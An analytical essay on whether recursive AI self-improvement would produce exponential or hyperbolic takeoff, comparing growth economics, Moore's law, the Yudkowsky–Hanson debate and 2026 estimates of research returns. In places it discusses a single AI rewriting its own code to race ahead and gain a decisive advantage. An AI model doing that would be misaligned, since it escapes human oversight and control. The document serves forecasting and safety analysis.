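# Does recursive self-improvement of AI produce exponential takeoff? The comparisons with economic growth and Moore's law

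## What the claim says, and how kinds of growth differ

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do part or all of the work of producing better AI systems, which then do that work better still. People disagree about how much this would speed up AI progress. Those who expect a large speedup and those who expect little both argue from the growth of the world economy and the improvement of computer chips, two older processes that also build on their own results.

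I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*. Nobody did, but this does little harm to the argument,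 which is about what happens once such a machine exists.

Good's few lines contain three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The opening claim is that AI takes over the work of improving AI. Good's definition implies this, since a machine that beats people at everything beats them at machine design. Actual systems become good at some parts of the work long before others. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that recent models have gained most on tasks like coding, where a program can check the answer, and that this doesn't show they are gaining on the other skills research requires. That seems a fair objection to applying Good's definition to today's systems, but it leaves open what would happen if they made similar gains on those other skills.

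The next claim is that the gains compound. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good implicitly assumes the design step repeats, so that one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building than the one before. The philosopher David Chalmers named this assumption the proportionality thesis, and Yudkowsky (2013) treats it as the key issue in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An increase in a system's intelligence has to yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each increase is smaller than the one before, the chain still exists but the gains dwindle.

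The last part of the claim is that the gains will compound faster than any before them. Good hardly argues for this beyond using the word "explosion". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that machines designing machines need not cause an explosion if ideas become harder to find or some other input slows the process.

### What a feedback loop settles

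In a positive feedback loop, more of something leads to still more of it. Ord's everyday example is a microphone near its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up the speaker's sound, which comes out louder and enters the microphone again. Cunningham and colleagues remark that arguably most technologies have such loops, and that AI has had them for a long time. The existence of a loop in AI research is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that takeoff will follow.

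The first nuclear reactor, which Yudkowsky uses as an illustration, shows that a feedback loop can level off or keep growing, and that its growth can be slow or fast. A neutron splits a uranium atom, which releases more neutrons, which split more atoms. Whether the neutron count keeps growing depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. In Chicago in December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the reactor a few inches at a time. While the average stayed below one, the count rose after each pull and then levelled off. Once the average reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. The doubling was this slow because some neutrons are released with a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring the average to 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth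 of a second.

Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy here, and the similarity is limited. In the reactor, the position of the rod sets the multiplier, which stays constant while the neutrons multiply. An AI that has become better at AI research may raise its own multiplier, or it may find the next improvement so much harder that the multiplier drops. Describing these changes requires an equation in which the growth rate can vary with the level reached.

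### Three regimes of growth

The usual equation is short:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of whatever is improving, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and k is a constant that scales that speed. The growth exponent p measures the feedback. When A rises by one percent, the speed of improvement rises by about p percent.

- If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed of improvement. The percentage growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last.
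- If p is exactly 1, growth is exponential: the percentage rate stays constant and every doubling takes equally long.
- If p is above 1, the percentage rate itself keeps climbing, doublings get shorter, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls this singular growth, and its best-known form is the hyperbola. (He also shows that other equations allow growth that is faster than exponential and never turns vertical.)

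Suppose, for example, that A starts at 1 and k is 0.35, or 35 percent a year. That is about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021) calls this a "stylized fact" and dates the doubling to the years from 1971 to 2010.

| Growth exponent p | First doubling (years) | Second doubling (years) | Third doubling (years) | A after one year | Years until A reaches 1,000 |
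|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.38 | 175 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.42 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.54 | 2.9 |

When p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times are 1.43 years, 0.71, 0.36 and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 2.86 years, when the curve turns vertical. When p = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and the sum of the doubling times has no limit. Cunningham and colleagues call this regime "fizzling out", which fairly describes the growth rate, but A still eventually exceeds any given number.

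After one year, the three curves reach 1.38, 1.42 and 1.54. Anyone with a rough measure of A and a year of data would struggle to tell which curve A was following.

Nobody needs to believe that growth would actually reach infinity, and Ord writes that he is not sure whether anyone working in the field does. All real growth ends eventually, and exponential growth commonly turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve that flattens when something runs short. The equation can include this limit as a subtracted term that is tiny at first and dominates when A is large. For AI, the limit might come from what silicon chips can do, what neural networks can do with a given amount of computation, or the supply of training data. Any of these could slow growth well before the limits of intelligence as such do.

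The exponent changes how A grows before growth stops. Suppose all three curves stop at 1,000 times the starting level. With p = 0.5, A takes 175 years to reach that ceiling, so for most purposes the ceiling does not matter. With p = 2, A takes less than three years, and it rises from 10 to 1,000 in the last three and a half months. A hyperbola could therefore be a good description for only a short time and still describe almost the whole rise in ability. The dispute about self-improving AI is over how far and how fast growth goes before it ends.

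### Where the exponent comes from

The letter A has stood for "whatever is improving", which is hard to specify for AI because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Economists who model the loop often use algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to reach a given AI ability. Efficiency rises as researchers find better methods. By one simple measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, much faster than Moore's law, though they add that a fuller account would consider other abilities and how the gains depend on scale.

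Who produces such gains, and at what cost? The tool that most of this literature uses comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Many growth models of the time implied that a bigger research effort should bring faster growth, and the record of the industrial countries did not fit. Jones modified them, and the resulting research equation allows for two kinds of friction. One is duplicated effort: twice as many researchers working at the same time may get less than twice as much done, because some of them chase the same result or get in each other's way. The other is that ideas get harder to find, so that each further percentage improvement takes more work than the last. In symbols:

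dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 1 there is no duplication, and at λ = 0.5 doubling the output takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0, a one percent improvement always takes the same effort. At β = 1, a fixed team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of what already exists.

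If the number of researchers is fixed, the growth exponent p is 1−β. So if ideas get harder to find at all, p is below 1, and a fixed team cannot sustain even exponential growth. In this model, the economy has grown steadily because the number of researchers has kept growing, which in the long run depends on population growth. The ratio λ/β, which many writers on AI call r, is the number of doublings of technology that come from one doubling of cumulative research effort.

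AI enters at L. If AI systems do all the research, then the research labour equals the computers available (C) multiplied by the efficiency with which they run AI researchers, which is A itself. Double the efficiency and the same machines run twice as many. Ord goes through the substitution of CA for L, which gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p has risen from 1−β to 1+λ−β. It exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, which is the same condition as r above 1. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, and if the doubled workforce can then achieve more than one further doubling of efficiency, the growth rate rises. For illustration, suppose λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.2, and the growth rate keeps rising even with a fixed stock of computers. If β is 0.8, then r is 0.75 and p is 0.8, and the growth rate falls even though AI does all the work.

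Whether full automation would cause an explosion therefore depends on the sizes of two numbers, and it could cause one even if ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues expect that both numbers could fall as other inputs, such as computing power for experiments, run short. In that case, the acceleration might be temporary.

These equations also don't quite describe what Good had in mind, because rising efficiency in them produces more AI researchers of the same quality, whereas he imagined cleverer ones. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards it as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and the best path presumably mixes the two. That sounds right to the extent that the same sort of research can improve intelligence. But the difference means that nobody has properly modelled Good's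 original claim, and the equations describe a related one.

Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β, written p above, while other authors use it for the ratio λ/β. The two quantities cross 1 together but otherwise differ. In the illustration just given, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. In some papers, Jones writes φ (phi) for 1−β. "Intelligence explosion" also has more than one meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use it only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas Good and Yudkowsky mean a steep rise that leaves human ability far behind, so an author who denies the infinity may still accept the steep rise. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People dispute its speed, and a "hard takeoff" is a very fast one.

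Yudkowsky sorts the main opinions into an "intelligence explosion", an "intelligence combustion" and an "intelligence fizzle", but warns that these are points on a spectrum.

Those who expect an explosion argue that human inventors have never been able to use their gains to build bigger, faster or better-designed brains. An AI could, they say, so its growth should be much faster than growth driven by humans.

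Those who expect combustion think AI will join an economy that already grows exponentially and gradually raise its growth rate, perhaps until the economy doubles every few months. They do not expect any single system to get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky roughly attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson.

Those who expect a fizzle argue that the easy improvements are made first, and that later ones take so much more work that even a vast number of machine researchers would add little.

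## The case that self-improvement would outrun human engineering

Yudkowsky's argument for an explosion took shape in 2008, when he debated AI takeoff with Hanson in a long series of blog posts, and he developed it in his 2013 paper. Evolution, human culture and modern industry have long produced improvements at rates we roughly know, so Yudkowsky must explain why AI would improve faster.

Yudkowsky answers that in all these cases the thing doing the improving stayed nearly the same. Natural selection kept working the same way, by preserving useful mutations, even as it built better brains. No *Homo erectus* used its brain to plan the next change to its genes. Later, people invented farming, science and computers. These inventions fed more people and freed more of them to invent, so progress built on itself, but nobody could use them to build a bigger or better-wired brain. Yudkowsky points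 out that all known technology has come from brains of roughly 1,250 cubic centimetres with the same basic parts.

An AI could improve the mind that does the work, whose quality stayed constant in every earlier growth record. Yudkowsky's 2008 example was writing a better method for storing and retrieving memories. A human programmer who succeeds has a better program, but an AI whose own memory uses such a method can also install the new one and start its next task with a better mind.

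For this reason he distrusts forecasts that extend old growth curves. He borrows the point from the economist Robert Lucas, who in 1976 criticised the use of the Phillips curve, an observed trade-off between unemployment and inflation. The trade-off had held while the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When the Fed gave that up to bring unemployment down further, employers and employees came to expect more inflation, and the curve shifted. Yudkowsky thinks past economic growth is the same kind of regularity, one that held while human brains stayed as they were. (Hanson replied that well-measured trends are a safer guide than new abstractions nobody has tested.)

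### Whether better minds are hard to find

The gains would still shrink if improvements got harder quickly enough, so Yudkowsky needs evidence that better minds are not too hard to find. He takes most of that evidence from human evolution.

Part of that evidence is how long human evolution took. If each step up in intelligence had needed ten times as much selection as the last, *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from the earlier *Australopithecus*, but it did not. Yudkowsky himself calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified, partly because selection for intelligence probably grew stronger along the way.

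Yudkowsky also argues from the size of the brain, which uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking using only 19 percent. If extra thinking brought little advantage, natural selection should have favored saving the energy, leaving our ancestors with smaller brains. Instead their brains grew, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Economists describe a similar effect in lighting, where cheaper light can lead people to spend more on it. Yudkowsky infers that better ways of thinking increased the advantage of having a still larger brain, though he concedes that this gives no usable number for how large the advantage was.

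Finally, he sees a lot of room for improvement above the human level. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and we do computer science with brains that evolved largely for outwitting one another. He knows of no reason why improvement should suddenly become much harder just past the human level.

I'd summarise none of this as proof, and neither does he.

The evolutionary record counts against the idea that intelligence gets exponentially harder to improve all the way up to the human level. It is weaker evidence about improvement beyond that level. It is also weaker evidence about how hard engineers would find the task, since Yudkowsky accepts that this almost certainly differs from how hard it was for evolution.

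The part of the argument about culture also needs a correction. In Jones's model, minds of constant ability produce exponential progress only if the number of researchers grows.

Good's machine had to surpass every human at everything before the explosion began. Yudkowsky thinks a much less capable machine could start it. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so a program much less clever than a computer scientist might do so too, if it could try many designs and use each gain immediately. To show how much the speed of reinvestment matters, he compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. Reinvested every hour, the second returns more than 6,000-fold over the year. An AI would therefore have good reason to rewrite its code before waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

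### Stall or run away

Some programs already improve themselves, but they stall. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, can compile its own code. This makes it faster once, but a second pass adds nothing. Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat, could revise its own rules of thumb, and made some useful revisions before its progress stopped.

Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI either to stall like this or to reach a level where each improvement leads to more and progress runs away. He thinks steady progress at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns at exactly the right rate. A reading group's summary of his post of 1 December 2008, in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls the likelihood of anything like human-scale progress "unbelievably low". The 2013 paper has a milder version, "bottleneck or breakthrough", in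 which some minds improve slowly and steadily, but only while they drift towards the level where progress runs away.

So he does not predict that self-improving AI would follow a plain exponential like that of the economy or computer chips. In the growth equation, growth is exponential only if p is exactly 1, and nothing obvious would keep it there. His claim is also about pace. An exponential that doubled every hour would clearly count as a runaway, but he finds doubling every year or two, decade after decade, implausible.

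Growth can look exponential even if p is not exactly 1. Suppose A starts out growing at 20 percent a year and rises a thousandfold. With p = 1, this takes 35 years. With p = 0.9, it takes 50 years, and the growth rate falls to 10 percent by the end. With p = 1.1, it takes 25 years, and the growth rate rises to 40 percent. Somebody living through either of the last two cases would probably call the growth roughly exponential. Such growth is unlikely if p could be anything between 0 and 3, but not if there is reason to think p is close to 1. When p is below 1, growth in this equation slows but never stops.

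In the follow-up post, *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematics could predict the trajectory quantitatively, because recursion would amplify every small irregularity. A commenter objected that he should then say he doesn't know what will happen, rather than call the middle outcome unlikely. Someone who can't predict the trajectory can still doubt the middle outcome if it covers only a narrow range of the possibilities, but the arithmetic above suggests that the range may be a good deal wider than that.

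### Bostrom's rate equation

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument does not assume an answer. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he writes that the rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into the system, whether from its developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* turns this into a differential equation and works through what happens when recalcitrance stays constant, falls or rises.

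Bostrom calls the point where the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined the crossover. It sounds like the moment when things take off, so it is worth working an example:

dI/dt = (c + I)/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, measured in the same units as the design effort it can supply, c is the effort from people, and R is recalcitrance. Suppose c is 10, I starts at 1, and R is 5 years. The total effort, c + I, starts at 11 and grows at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. The crossover comes after about 3 years, when the total reaches 20 and the system contributes 10, as much as people do. The total still grows at 20 percent a year after that.

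The system's percentage growth falls from 220 percent a year at the start to 40 percent at the crossover, and then towards 20 percent, because the human effort is large compared with the system at first and small later. The feedback still makes a big difference. If people did all the work, the value of I would rise by 2 units a year and reach 21 after ten years, whereas with the system helping it reaches about 71. But the feedback is present from the start, and nothing new happens when the system's share passes one half.

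The result changes if recalcitrance depends on I. In the table below, all three versions start with the same values, and I initially grows by 2.2 units a year.

| Recalcitrance | Time to crossover | Speed at crossover (units per year) | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as I rises (R = 5/I) | 0.9 years | 40 | I reaches infinity after 1.2 years |
| Stays at 5 | 3.0 years | 4 | Growth approaches 20 percent a year |
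| Rises with I (R = 5I) | 15 years | 0.4 | Growth slows towards 0.2 units a year |

In every row, the system eventually does most of the work of improving itself, even in the row where progress has become very slow by then. So evidence that AI does most of the work of AI research would not by itself show that progress is about to accelerate. We would also need to know how recalcitrance is changing.

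Supporters do have a reason to expect the effort needed for each unit of improvement to fall. If a team of constant size doubles a system's ability at regular intervals, each unit must take less effort as the system improves, which is the case in the top row. People alone would then produce exponential growth, and adding the system's own growing effort would make the curve go vertical. Hoffman reports that Bostrom mentions Moore's law as a possible example, but both note that the effort put into chips has also grown, which makes the example much less clear.

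### The argument in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives a more cautious version of the argument, with far more data. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark work at companies trying to automate AI research, so they know the work firsthand and have a stake in how people see it.

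An intelligence explosion would occur if AI sped up AI progress so much that years of advances took months or less. The argument is mainly about software, because developers can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. On this account, AI systems add to the research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

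Such a workforce could number in the millions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has the computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems and that all of this computing power goes to research.

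They accept that feedback is not new, since better chips have long helped engineers design better chips. But they think AI differs in how much of the work the technology does. As AI takes over more tasks from people, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the research that leads to the next one. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about the missing constant, but they treat the change as a matter of degree.

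Yudkowsky infers from history that the loop must either stall or run away, whereas they ask whether it could overcome particular obstacles, beginning with the fact that ideas get harder to find. For this they use r, the returns to research, which has to exceed 1 for a fully automated loop to accelerate. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that r is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, but the 90 percent intervals are wide, and in two of the subfields they extend well below 1.

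Chan and colleagues take these central estimates at face value and calculate how fast progress would accelerate. Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the growth rate by about 31 percent, so the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for training efficiency, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at first, and a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks.

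This calculation uses a λ above 1, which is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers at one time more than doubles what they get done. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort as a reason to expect less than double. If r is right but λ and β are both half as large, the same tenfold acceleration takes about 32 months. That would still be very fast, so the conclusion holds, but the figure of a year and a half depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured well.

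The calculation also leaves out computing power and data. Testing new methods takes computing power, and if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, limited evidence suggests that software alone could not produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues do not know whether experiments must grow this much, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials. They expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace beyond 2028, although AI systems can generate their own training data where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. They have little direct evidence on how much other obstacles, such as tasks that are hard to automate or training runs that take three months or more, would matter.

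They also acknowledge that the estimates of r might be wrong. The estimates come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. On the other hand, most of the estimates omit improvements made after a model's initial training, so the true value could be higher. Economists have tested these equations on technologies that grew a few percent a year, and nobody knows how well the equations hold at the rates in question here.

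They conclude that a path to a software-driven explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence. They say that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to trigger one, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Saying that an explosion is possible is a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, which is that the alternatives are unlikely.

### What AI researchers think

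Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen raised technical doubts that growth would be explosive, so at least 11 did both. Only one or two rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement altogether (the paper gives both figures).

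Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental progress, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. To explain the difference, a former researcher at a leading company said that people there had seen objections from a few years earlier turn out to be false. An academic said that raising the subject at a university risked ridicule, and sceptics pointed out that AI companies have investors to impress. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, so the gap need not come from what they learn there.

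Across these divisions, 15 of the 25 distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can easily produce many ideas.

The sample can't show how common any of these opinions is, because most of the 182 people the interviewers invited did not take part, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The interviews took place a year before Chan and colleagues wrote, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

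The answers are also hard to read as support for a particular growth curve. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time", with exponential growth as the result. But if each round brings at least the same proportional gain in less time, growth is faster than exponential. A participant who accepted this definition could have had either curve in mind. One company researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement, saying that the process seemed much more gradual and was already happening.

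## The case that it would be faster economic growth

Robin Hanson, the economist on the other side of the 2008 debate, sees nothing new in a technology that helps to improve itself. Machine tools already make parts for better machine tools, and he sees AI that works on AI as another of the many such feedback loops in the economy.

Hanson thinks that within a century the world economy could begin doubling every few weeks, but he doubts that one AI or one company could grow that fast while everybody else stayed behind. In a post that now appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that most critics of his scenario object to the "fast" part, while Hanson objected to the "local" part.

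### Engelbart's tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool. It picks a set of tools that help to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and repeats the process until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

He then pointed to Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who had come close to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 it showed the mouse, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on tools that would help it make better tools. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding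 and the team dispersed. Its ideas spread across the world, but they never made the team unusually productive, even at improving its own tools.

Hanson's explanation is that making a tool work well takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubts it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software.

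Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would have failed, but for a different reason. Suppose Engelbart thought his tools would make a writer 20 percent more productive, but only a tenth of the work he hoped to save came from using the typewriter. The gain is then 2 percent, because the hard part happens in the writer's brain, which the tools don't improve. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 percent. These limits would not apply in the same way to an UberTool that was itself a mind and could take over more and more of the work that outsiders do.

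So the two of them disagree less about Engelbart than about what share of the progress an AI project uses could come from the project itself. If the share is 1 percent, the project may as well sell its improvements. If it is 80 percent, the same 50 percent improvement speeds the project up by 40 percent, and keeping the improvement secret starts to look attractive. Engelbart's story is good evidence that an early lead and a feedback loop aren't enough. But it can't settle what happens when a tool replaces its maker, because Engelbart's tools never replaced him.

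### Why the leader might not get away

Hanson expects the share to stay low. In his account, the best competitor gets further ahead of the rest when quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. The gap narrows when firms buy inputs from each other, when they use common standards, and when information leaks, because rivals can then copy what works. One early form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth. Farming and industry were much less one-sided, and Hanson thinks this is mainly because information leaked more easily by then.

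He also thinks people who write about the future tend to imagine groups that are far too self-sufficient, such as space colonies that make everything they need or a laboratory that doesn't depend on anyone else's discoveries. He calls these dreams of autarky. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but less so than groups that trade.

In 2010 Hanson also compared minds to cities, because he thinks both work by getting a great many details right. Land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, yet nobody has a deep theory of why it works so well. Someone who found one could in principle design a vastly better city, sell the land and get very rich, but Hanson doesn't expect this to happen.

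This is the weakest part of his case because it assumes that no single idea could make a mind much better all at once, which Yudkowsky denies. The historical evidence about copying is stronger, but it comes from times when the innovators were people, who spread ideas by talking, changing jobs and selling things.

In 2008 Hanson put the chance of a single AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put it above 10 percent. Both figures were for AI that programmers write by hand, though Hanson thought software copies of human brains would probably come first. Today's leading systems learn from data instead, so the figures don't directly apply to them.

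### Which past to compare with

A dispute about method underlies this disagreement. Hanson argued that no description of a thing is the deepest one for every purpose. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length and the mass of its head, but to judge it as wall decoration you need its colour and texture. To analyse a sudden speedup caused by stronger feedback, he would use the concepts of growth economics, which thousands of researchers have tried out on other cases over decades, rather than Yudkowsky's own concepts, which hardly anybody else had used.

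Yudkowsky had argued that history speeds up when something changes the process of improvement itself, as writing and science did. Hanson tried to test this by checking whether the great jumps in growth followed from such changes. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking arose in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

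Yudkowsky replied that he had not meant to predict growth rates, which are a poor measure of how fast designs improve. For example, a wolf that hunts 20 percent better but burns 10 percent more energy may leave the world with fewer wolves. His point is fair, but it rules out growth rates as evidence for his theory as well as against it. Hanson asked why, in that case, anyone should expect the next such change to cause a speedup.

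### Growth in modes

Hanson's own forecast comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he first circulated in 1998 and revised in 2000. He fitted a series of exponentials, each faster than the one before, to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the estimates are based on population and the assumption that people lived near subsistence.

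He did this in two ways. One adds four exponentials together. The other, which he prefers, uses three and lets each changeover be sudden or gradual. He also lists the growth of animal brains before humans, for comparison.

| Mode of growth | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, sum of four |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
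| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
| Unnamed in-between mode | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |

In the preferred model, foraging grew about 150 times as fast as brains did, farming grew about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry grows about 140 times as fast as farming. If the next speedup is as large as one of these, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

Hanson calls this a "remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but with the sum of four exponentials, the same method gives anything from 0.05 years (under three weeks) to 4 years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years when he announced an early version on a mailing list. In the abstract of the final version, he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days rather than years.

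The starting point of 6.3 years is also doubtful, because the world economy has never grown that fast. In the preferred model, industry is a growth mode still taking over from farming, with the halfway point in 2020, and output should by now be doubling about every 12 years. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists a doubling that took 20 years and ended in 1995, followed by one that took more than 20. Hanson rounds the industrial figure to 15 years in his later post *The Great Cycle Rule*. With that figure, the speedup from farming to industry shrinks to about 60-fold, and another speedup of that size would give a doubling time of three months.

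Three months would still be astonishing, so the correction doesn't change his main point. A bigger problem is that he infers a rule from only two economic transitions, or three if the brains are counted. His forecast of when the next transition will come is even less reliable. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as foraging or farming did, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120.

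Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and comparing their predictions with actual growth in world output by 2000. The sum of four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold growth. The actual figure was 37-fold. Others interpret the same historical record as one continuous acceleration, but according to *A note on historical economic growth*, either interpretation leaves a good chance of explosive growth this century.

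The trend also doesn't explain what would cause the faster growth. Hanson has a separate economic model of what happens when machines can do human work. A reader's comment on his post *Testing My Growth Model* quotes the model's result as 45 percent growth a year, which doubles output every 18 months. That is more than thirty times slower than doubling every two weeks, so anyone who accepts Hanson's general view still has to choose between the two rates.

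Yudkowsky complained that the trend predicts the same growth rate whatever the next big invention is. It implies monthly doubling for both a self-improving AI and a series of pills that each add five IQ points, which he thought much too slow for the AI and much too fast for the pills. Hanson answered that his estimate was for when nobody yet knows what the invention will be. This is a reasonable defence, but it means the estimate could change a good deal once we know the invention is AI.

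### Christiano's argument from weaker AI

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018), then at OpenAI, makes a related case that doesn't depend on growth modes. He describes the dispute as between a breakthrough inside a small group and a continuous acceleration spread more widely, and he finds the second more likely.

For most things, a slightly worse version is easier to make than the thing itself. Many people will be trying to build powerful AI, so somebody will build the slightly worse version first. That version would change the world almost as much. It would also speed up research, including AI research, so the stronger system would arrive in a world that was already changing fast.

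People call this "slow takeoff", but the name is misleading because AI would transform the economy earlier than in a fast takeoff. Christiano thinks those who expect a fast takeoff picture a world much like that of 2018 just before somebody gains a decisive advantage, whereas he pictures a world where "everything is already going crazy" by then.

Christiano also made a testable prediction that a four-year period in which world output doubles will end before the first one-year doubling begins, and that an eight-year doubling will likewise come before a two-year one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, against roughly 3 percent in recent decades. He would be wrong if growth went from 3 percent to 100 percent a year with hardly any time in between. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of a later debate between the two, reports that he gave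 such a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

The test measures how sharply growth accelerates, which is not quite the same as whether it jumps. If world output follows the growth equation, Christiano is right when p is below 3 and wrong when it is above 3. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so a four-year doubling ends two years before the one-year doubling begins. With p = 4, each doubling takes an eighth as long as the last, and the first one-year doubling begins about seven months before any four-year doubling has finished, although the curve is smooth.

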